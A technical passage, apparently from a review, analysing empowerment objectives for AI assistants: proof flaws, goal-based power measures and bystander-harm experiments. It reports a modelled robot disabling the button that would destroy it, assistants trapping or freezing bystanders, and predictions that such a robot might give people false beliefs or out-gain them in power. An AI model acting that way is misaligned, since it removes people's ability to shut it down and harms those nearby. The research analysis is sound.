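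Lemma B.2 gives a lower bound of log *k* − (β/*e*)² on the entropy of a noisy choice among *k* options with values between 0 and 1. The bound is correct, because the entropy is never more than β²/8 below log *k*, and β²/8 is slightly less than (β/*e*)². However, the proof treats one good option among many bad ones as the worst case, which isn't always right. With four options and a small β, two good options lower the entropy further.

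**Lemma B.3** combines this with the definition of mutual information to limit how much an action reveals about the reward:

$$I(R; A^H \mid \text{history}) \le \left(\frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathbb{E}[Q]\right)^2$$

*Q* is the expected discounted reward after an action. Lemma B.2 supports a different upper limit, (β/*e*)² times the average of Δ², where Δ is the difference in value between the person's best and worst action for a given goal. The proof replaces Δ with the advantage of the person's choice over a random one, which is smaller, and moves the square outside the average. If the choice makes a difference of 1 for half of the possible goals and none for the rest, the average of the squares is 0.5 but the square of the average is 0.25. Both changes make the proof's upper limit lower than the one the lemma supports.

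The proof then drops the random choice from the comparison, which raises the limit again, but the limit is still too low. In the hall, the average value is about 0.098, so the lemma's limit on what an action reveals about the reward is 0.0013 nats, while the actual amount is about 0.0034 nats.

The lemma also covers sequences of actions, but the count in its proof is wrong. Ten choices among five actions give 5¹⁰ possible sequences, with an entropy of up to 16.1 nats. The proof uses the logarithm of the number of steps times the number of actions, which is only ln(10 × 5) ≈ 3.9 nats. Even with the right count, Lemma B.2 wouldn't apply to a whole sequence, because the person chooses one action at a time and each action can add its own (β/*e*)².

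In its final step, the proof cites the chain rule for mutual information to replace the sum over all time steps with the information in a finite block of actions. The chain rule would justify this only if the block covered every step in the sum. The proof also replaces *Q*, the value at a later moment, with *J*, the value at the start. In the limit, this second replacement is harmless on average because the first few steps make up a negligible share of an endless run. But the difference matters at γ = 0.9, the setting used in the experiments. For someone ten steps from the only room they value, the value at the start is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the value on arrival.

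In the hall, the left side of the theorem approaches √2.30 = 1.52 and the right side is about 0.04, so the theorem is false under its stated assumptions.

If the person can move freely between the ten rooms, the inequality holds as γ approaches 1, but only because effective empowerment approaches zero, which is less than *J*. No single step changes the long-run average, so the values of all actions become equal and a noisily rational person with a fixed β ends up choosing at random. With β = 1, the inequality starts to hold at a γ of about 0.9997, an average horizon of more than 3,300 steps. The same limit applies in any finite environment where the person can always return to every state, so the theorem can't be used to tell which of two assistants is better there. ESR's experimental results don't depend on the theorem.

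### Revealing a goal and causing an outcome

The idea behind Lemma B.1 is still important when estimating influence over a long horizon. For example, a walker lives in one of two houses, one in the north of a town and one in the south, and the assistant considers both equally likely. At the first junction, the walker turns towards home 90% of the time, but all the roads connect, and they are always home by nightfall.

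By watching the first turn, the assistant gains 0.53 bits of information about where the walker will be at night. Yet the turn has no effect on where they end up, because a walker who turned the wrong way would still get home. The turn predicts the destination because the walker's home influences both. The weathervane caused the same problem, but an estimator could solve it by including the weathervane in the state. Here the estimator would have to include the person's goal, which the assistant doesn't know.

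With *G* for the goal, the two sources of information satisfy

$$I(A^H; S^+ \mid s) \le I(A^H; G \mid s) + I(A^H; S^+ \mid s, G)$$

The first term on the right measures what the action reveals about the goal, and the second measures what the action adds once the goal is known. For the walker, the first term is 0.53 bits and the second is zero.

An assistant that maximises the left side may therefore work against the walker. If it built a shortcut that made both turns equally quick, the walker would turn at random and get home sooner, but the score would fall from 0.53 bits to zero. If it instead flooded the longer route to each house, the walker would always turn the right way, and the score would rise to 1 bit even though the walker had lost a route. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite work in which agents increase or reduce the information their actions carry about a goal, to share or hide their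 intentions. Controlling this information is useful, but it is a form of communication rather than influence over the outcome.

Information about the goal has some connection with success. If the assistant locked the walker out of both houses, the first turn would no longer predict where they spend the night. But mutual information doesn't distinguish getting home from reliably ending up at the wrong house. If the assistant secretly took every northerner south and every southerner north, the first turn would predict the destination just as well as before, but only walkers who noticed the pattern and changed their behaviour could get home.

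### People who want fewer options

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives its own counterexample: a family with a child can travel to far fewer places on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't stop people from having children. Suppose a couple can choose among 16 destinations (4 bits) now, but only four (2 bits) with a child. An assistant that counted only destinations would have a reason to discourage them from having one.

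A broader account of the state might reverse this, since parents have a lot of influence over a child's life. But it would be odd if the assistant's support depended on whether that influence exceeded 2 bits. Many commitments are valuable partly because they remove options. Someone who gives a friend their car keys before going to a bar wants to be unable to drive home. An assistant that handed the keys back would increase their options and defeat their plan. The leader whose goal lay in a dead end had a smaller version of the same problem.

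Instrumental convergence doesn't rule out such cases, because it holds for most reward functions rather than all. A person's decision to make a commitment is good evidence that their goals are among the exceptions.

Options that nobody values cause a different error. If a person's home is on the left and ten empty storerooms are on the right, going right is best in ten out of eleven reassignments of the rewards. This count gives each storeroom the same weight as the home. People almost always want to go home, so an assistant that relied on the count would be wrong almost every time.

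A person can also get what they want without having any influence. If a robot takes someone to the kitchen whatever they do, their empowerment is zero, even if they wanted to go there. If they can name any of four rooms and the robot takes them to it, their empowerment is 2 bits. They may still choose the kitchen, but they could have gone elsewhere if they had wanted to. Having that option matters a lot when the robot might be wrong about the goal, and much less when the person is tired and only wants to get there.

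### Weighting options by use

Effective empowerment avoids the storeroom problem, because rooms the person never enters add nothing to the score, but it still counts commitment as a loss. If the couple currently visit all 16 destinations equally often, having a child lowers their effective empowerment from 4 bits to 2, just as it lowers their capacity, because they would give up options they use. Past behaviour is also weak evidence about a choice that people make only once or twice in their lives. And people can use options without valuing them, as the programmer's arbitrary variable names showed.

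### Power as the ability to attain goals

Another reply is to change what the assistant measures. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, argue that the original measure has no clear connection with people's ability to attain goals. Their alternative considers many possible goals, each of which is a set of states the person might want. For each goal *g*, the robot estimates *C_g*, the probability that the person would attain it if they tried, discounted for delay. The person's power is then

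$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Someone who can attain any of *k* goals with certainty has log₂ *k* bits, the same as capacity in a deterministic world. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so the measure favours reliability. With ζ = 2, two goals that are certain to succeed give 1 bit, while four goals that each succeed half the time give zero.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of requirements. For example, goals the person can't attain shouldn't count, delaying every goal equally shouldn't change which situation ranks higher, and power over two unrelated parts of life should add up. They suggest ζ = 2 because it produces a symmetrical scale. If the only goals are four final rooms, full control scores 2 bits, a fixed outcome scores 0, and a random outcome scores −2.

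For a perfectly rational person making a single choice, with ζ = 1 and each outcome as a goal, this measure is never lower than capacity. For example, the lamp that shows the wrong colour one time in ten has a capacity of 0.53 bits but scores 0.85 on this measure. The measure's main practical advantage is that it can fall below capacity when the person is less rational.

Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has a given reader pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that the reader has the power to win. They therefore define a second version of power that uses the best policy the agent knows about rather than the best one that exists. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the goal-based measure, lists reasons people fall short of the best policy, including missing information,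 slips in carrying out an action, and cognitive limits.

Menus show how this changes an assistant's behaviour. Suppose each item on a menu fulfils a different goal, and a noisily rational person with β = 3 tries to pick the one they want:

| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Goal-based power (ζ = 2) | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
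| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

A robot that maximises capacity would make the menu as long as possible. Heitzig and Potham prove that their robot would choose about (*e*^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) items, which is 19 here. That is still too long for most purposes, because the person gets the wrong item nearly half the time. At the preferred menu size, the chance of success is about (ζ − 1)/ζ, so when ζ = 2 it is about one half for any β that makes the menu reasonably long. A designer who wanted people to succeed about 90% of the time would need ζ = 10, which would shrink the menu to two items.

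The measure also gives the robot a reason to ask for confirmation. If the person gives or confirms the wrong command 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of the right result by 1%, asking once raises their discounted chance of getting that result from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time would lower it slightly. Capacity doesn't account for mistakes, so it gives the robot no reason to ask. The robot would also have a reason to commit publicly to how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

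The robot's predicted behaviour does not always serve the person's wishes. In a model with two buttons, the robot usually lets the person pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently remove help that the person's power depends on. This would obstruct someone who wants to get rid of the robot. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, so they have the robot favour higher scores without always choosing the highest. They have analysed only small models so far and leave larger tests to later work.

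The measure doesn't solve the problem of commitment either. "Have a child" is now one of the couple's 17 goals, so an assistant that always prevented it would lose only that goal, while the couple would lose 12 destinations if they had the child. An assistant that looks far enough ahead still has a reason to put the child off. The measure also depends on how finely the designer divides goals. Heitzig and Potham note that some goals come in many more variations than others, and the 16 destinations could just as well be one goal called "travel".

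### Adding beliefs about the goal

Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot start by treating all goals alike, then give more weight to goals that seem more likely given the person's behaviour. The sum in their formula becomes an average weighted by the robot's current beliefs about the person's goals. By changing how quickly those beliefs adapt, a designer could choose anything from a purely empowering agent to one that mainly infers goals.

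This can handle the couple's case. Suppose the assistant assigns a 60% probability to a child being what they most want, and divides the other 40% equally among the 16 destinations. If they have the child, they can attain that goal and four of the destinations, for a total weight of 0.6 + 4 × 0.025 = 0.7. If they don't, they can reach all 16 destinations, for a total of 0.4. The assistant would support their having a child once it assigned that goal a probability above 43%.

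The method brings back some of the risks of goal inference, but in a milder form. If the assistant wrongly assigned the same 60% probability that a couple wanted a child when they wanted to travel, it would accept the loss of 12 of their destinations. It would still protect those destinations if its estimate stayed below 43%. It would also need a model of how people behave when they want a child, and it would have few observations of the couple because the decision is so rare.

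## Effects on people the assistant is not helping

An assistant that helps one person in a home or a hospital usually has other people around it. If it maximises only that person's empowerment, it has no reason to protect anyone else's. In a study first posted in November 2025, Yang and colleagues tested how often such an assistant leaves a bystander worse off.

In one of the grids, the person starts in a corner behind a box, and the bystander is in a narrow hallway. The assistant pushes the box aside, which helps the person but blocks the bystander's way out. It then leaves the box there, although it could pull the box back. Each of the two people earns a reward independently, and both can stand on the goal at once, so they are not competing. The person would have done just as well if the assistant had stepped out of the way, but the assistant's objective gave it no reason to prefer that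 harmless option.

In other situations, the assistant can raise the person's measured empowerment by shutting the bystander away. People in these grids can't walk through each other, so a wandering bystander makes the results of the person's actions less certain, much as the wind did at the junction.

### Measuring the bystander's loss

To measure harm to a bystander, one has to compare the trained assistant with some other assistant, called the reference. Yang and colleagues define bystander disempowerment as

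$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

Here *J_B* is the expected discounted total of the bystander's effective empowerment over a run, π_ref is the reference assistant's policy, and π_A is the trained assistant's policy. If the total is 20 bits with the reference assistant and 14 with the trained assistant, the bystander has lost 6 bits.

The study includes a theorem about trade-off actions, which raise the person's long-run empowerment by at least δ_U and lower the bystander's by at least δ_B, compared with the reference. Let η measure how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference would in the same states, with later actions counting less. The extra trade-off actions alone reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least η × δ_B. The bystander ends up disempowered if the rest of the comparison doesn't cancel this loss. With η at 5 and δ_B at 0.4 bits,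 the loss is at least 2 bits, so the bystander is disempowered if the rest offsets less than 2 bits.

The theorem relies heavily on its condition. The loss assigned to each action includes everything that happens afterwards, so the same harm can count several times. Suppose the assistant takes ten steps to reach a box and push it, which costs the bystander 1 bit in total. Without discounting, each step can have a loss of 1 bit, making 10 bits, and the rest of the comparison must correct for the extra 9 bits. The theorem describes how small trade-offs can add up to disempowerment, but it doesn't predict which environments will produce them. Yang and colleagues suspect that bottlenecks matter most, such as a hallway that only one person can use at a time.

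### How often it happened

The revised study used 400 generated layouts of 5 by 5 cells and gave the assistant four levels of ability. At two levels, the assistant walks around the grid and can only push boxes or can also pull them. At the other two, it has no body and can move any box to a free neighbouring cell, and at one of these it can also freeze the bystander for a few steps.

The assistant estimates empowerment over three steps, using rollouts that move everyone at random after the first action. Both simulated people actually take the shortest path to their goals. The reference is an assistant that acts uniformly at random. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with the reference:

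| Assistant's abilities | Maximises empowerment | Infers the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Has a body (two levels) | 43% and 56% | 49% and 61% |
| Has no body, moves any box | 31% | 58% |
| Has no body, moves any box, can freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Goal inference disempowered the bystander more often at every level, so the problem isn't specific to empowerment. The differences of five or six percentage points for assistants with a body could be due to chance, but the difference when the assistant could freeze people is far too large to be chance.

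These rates are useful for comparing methods, but they don't show how often an assistant would harm bystanders in a real home. The program that generates the layouts starts the bystander where boxes can trap them, and keeps the other boxes away from the bystander's shortest path. The assistant can therefore harm the bystander a lot but help them only a little. If both people started behind the same locked door, an assistant that opened it for one would help the other too.

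Some assistants harmed the bystander by standing on the bystander's goal, narrowing a passage, or leaving the bystander trapped or frozen. Limiting what the assistant could do did not reliably prevent this harm. In the first version's hand-designed grids, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the person less than one that could do both, yet it disempowered the bystander about as much.

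Measured bystander disempowerment can also understate the harm. Someone in open space who can step in four directions or stay still has a one-step capacity of 2.32 bits. An assistant that stands on one neighbouring cell lowers this only to 2 bits, even if that cell was the bystander's goal. This happens because having influence is different from being able to attain a goal, a mismatch that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe.

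The grids also cover only people who share a space. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants built on language models, uses the broader category of "non-user", which includes people whom an assistant affects through information about them or through its outputs. An assistant that drafts a complaint about a colleague could affect that colleague's options, but a count of reachable cells wouldn't measure that effect.

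### Why the assistant seldom froze the bystander

An assistant that knows or infers the person's goal can benefit from freezing a bystander who might get in the way. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment assistant had less reason to do this because its simulations moved the bystander at random. The estimate didn't include the bystander's actual route, so stopping the bystander from following it brought little measured benefit.

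This is a hypothesis, and some evidence suggests that it isn't the full explanation. A bystander who moves at random can still block the person, so freezing the bystander could make the person's results more predictable. In one hand-designed grid from the first version, assistants that maximised empowerment did learn to freeze the bystander, and did so more often as training went on. A direct test would be to give the simulations the bystander's real policy and check whether the assistant freezes the bystander more often.

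If the hypothesis is right, the low rate of 27% results partly from a wrong human action model. A more accurate model of the bystander could make the assistant better at helping the person but also more dangerous to the bystander.

### Adding the bystander to the objective

A simple remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this joint objective on 110 versions of one grid, which differed only in the positions of keys and goals. An assistant that maximised only the person's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. An appendix to the paper's first version instead reports a rise in 51 layouts (48%) and no rise in the other 55.

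The changes were small. In the layouts where the bystander gained, their empowerment ended up about 2% higher than with a random assistant. The 106 layouts are also similar to one another, because they share the same walls, boxes and starting positions. The empowerment estimate doesn't depend on anyone's goal, so the assistant faced nearly the same problem each time.

The joint objective significantly raised the bystander's reward and lowered that of the person being helped, compared with maximising only the helped person's empowerment. In the original layout, both people still did better than with a random assistant. Whether this trade-off is an improvement depends on how much the assistant owes each of them, which the experiment can't determine. The objective also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which becomes harder as the number of bystanders grows.

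Giving each bystander their own assistant can create new problems, even if it seems fairer. *Worse Together* (2026) found that, in four environments, separate language model agents for several users often did worse than a single coordinator. Some agents left work unfinished, and some users' requests never reached an agent or had no effect on it. The size and direction of the difference varied with the model and the environment, and the study didn't test agents that maximise empowerment.

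### Worse off than with what?

The choice of reference can decide whether an assistant counts as harmful. Suppose a bystander has 2 bits of empowerment with the trained assistant, 1.5 with a random one and 2.5 with one that does nothing. The trained assistant has empowered the bystander by 0.5 bits relative to the random assistant but disempowered them by 0.5 bits relative to the one that does nothing. In the generated grids, the bystander's path starts out clear and a random assistant may block it, so using an assistant that does nothing as the reference would probably give higher rates of disempowerment.

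Research on side effects has had to deal with the same choice. It often penalises an agent for moving the world away from a baseline, and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) shows that different baselines lead to different behaviour. Applied to losses of a bystander's empowerment, they would work as follows:

- **The starting state.** The assistant has a reason to prevent losses that it didn't cause. If a shop is about to close for the night, it may try to keep the shop open.
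- **Doing nothing from the start.** An assistant that has pushed a box into the hallway keeps paying a penalty until it pulls the box back.
- **Doing nothing at the current step.** The assistant pays when it pushes the box, but not for leaving it there, because the box would also stay there if the assistant did nothing now. It therefore has no reason to clear the hallway.

Doing nothing from the start looks like the best baseline in this example, but using it can lead an agent to undo the useful results of its work. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have fallen off and broken, so the penalty treats an intact vase as an unwanted change. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back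 on the belt. A penalty that counts only losses would reduce this problem for bystanders.

Doing nothing isn't always safe either. If the assistant is driving a car, doing nothing would probably cause a crash, so almost any treatment of a passenger looks good by comparison. Lindner and colleagues also argue that a measure of change can't by itself determine which changes are bad. For example, most people would want an assistant to lock a medicine cabinet, even though this reduces a visiting child's options.

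### Aggregating power fairly

The weights on each person's empowerment matter as much as the reference. Suppose an assistant can leave a box where it is, which gives the person 0 bits and the bystander 3. It can also push the box into the hallway, which gives the person 5 bits and the bystander 0, or into an alcove, which gives each of them 2. Under the joint objective, the assistant chooses the hallway because it has the highest total, 5 bits. It would choose the alcove only if the bystander's bits counted more than 1.5 times as much as the person's.

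Heitzig and Potham propose a formula that gives more weight to whoever has less power. It starts from each person's goal-based power, *I_h*, and combines everyone's power at one moment as

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The parameter ξ, which is greater than 0, sets how strongly the formula favours the least powerful people. With ξ = 1, raising someone from 0 bits to 1 reduces the sum inside the logarithm 1,024 times as much as raising someone from 10 bits to 11. At this setting, the score is −0.17 bits if the box stays where it is, −0.04 if it goes in the hallway and 1 if it goes in the alcove, so the assistant chooses the alcove.

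Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of requirements. Everyone must count equally, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the total as long as it doesn't reverse their positions, and adding an all-powerful person must change nothing. Some losses to one person must also be so large that no gain to a single equally powerful person can offset them.

The formula gives special protection to a person's last bit, which is a choice between two goals they can attain with certainty. No gains to *k* other people who start with 1 bit each can outweigh one person's drop from 1 bit to 0 if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, this guarantee covers gains to only one other person, and the loss would be outweighed if two others each went from 1 bit to 3. Protection against gains to a million others would require ξ to be about 20.

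The protection also depends on how much power the others start with. With ξ = 1, the assistant would take away one person's last bit if this gave 2 bits to someone who had none. The formula is less strict among people with many options. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* calculates that two extra options for someone equally powerful, or five for someone with twice as many options, can make up for one person's loss of one option.

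### Power over time

To compare whole futures, Heitzig and Potham combine the values of *P* at different times:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[Z^{\rho}\right], \qquad Z = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma_r^{k}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_{t+k})}$$

*Z* adds up a penalty for low power at each moment of one possible future, and the expectation averages over possible futures. The robot's discount factor, γ_r, gives less weight to later moments. The parameter η favours steady power over a mixture of high and low, and is not the frequency of trade-off actions here. With η = 1 and no discounting, two moments at 2 bits each are better than one at 1 bit and one at 3. The parameter ρ discourages gambles with people's power.

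The formula combines power across people at each moment before combining the results over time, so the result doesn't depend on whether the same person always has less. Suppose one person has 3 bits of power today and another has 0, and tomorrow they can either swap or stay as they are. *P* is the same on both days in either case, so taking turns scores no better than leaving the same person with 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that first combines each person's power over their lifetime. With ξ = 2 and the other parameters set to 1, that version would score taking turns higher. They chose the original order mainly for practical reasons, including that it provides a measure of everyone's current power.

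### What such an assistant would do

Heitzig and Potham predict that a robot with this objective would usually divide resources equally between two people, favouring one only if power rose very steeply with resources. They also predict that it would tend to follow social norms that help people attain their goals, and that it would be reluctant to give anyone the means to harm others.

Heitzig and Potham predict, from informal reasoning, that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would lead them to cooperate less well. They also predict that it might gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. In an experiment in the earlier version of the work, a robot fetched a key, opened a door and moved out of the way. Only one simulated person was present, so the experiment didn't test how the robot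 would divide power among several people.

An assistant that follows this objective doesn't prioritize its user over strangers, which a buyer may not want. Heitzig and Potham therefore suggest using the measure as a constraint. The assistant would help its user, perhaps by inferring their goal, but could take only actions that aren't expected to reduce long-run aggregate power below its present level.

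This constraint wouldn't always protect a bystander. Pushing the box into the hallway raises *P* from −0.17 to −0.04, so the constraint allows it if the change is permanent. An assistant that serves only the person would then choose the hallway over the alcove and leave the bystander with no power. Increasing ξ wouldn't help, because *P* counts everyone equally. Raising the person from 0 to 5 bits while the bystander falls from 3 to 0 changes *P* by the same amount as leaving the person at 0 and raising the bystander from 3 to 5. To rule this out, the designer would need a separate limit on how much each bystander can lose and a baseline for measuring that loss.
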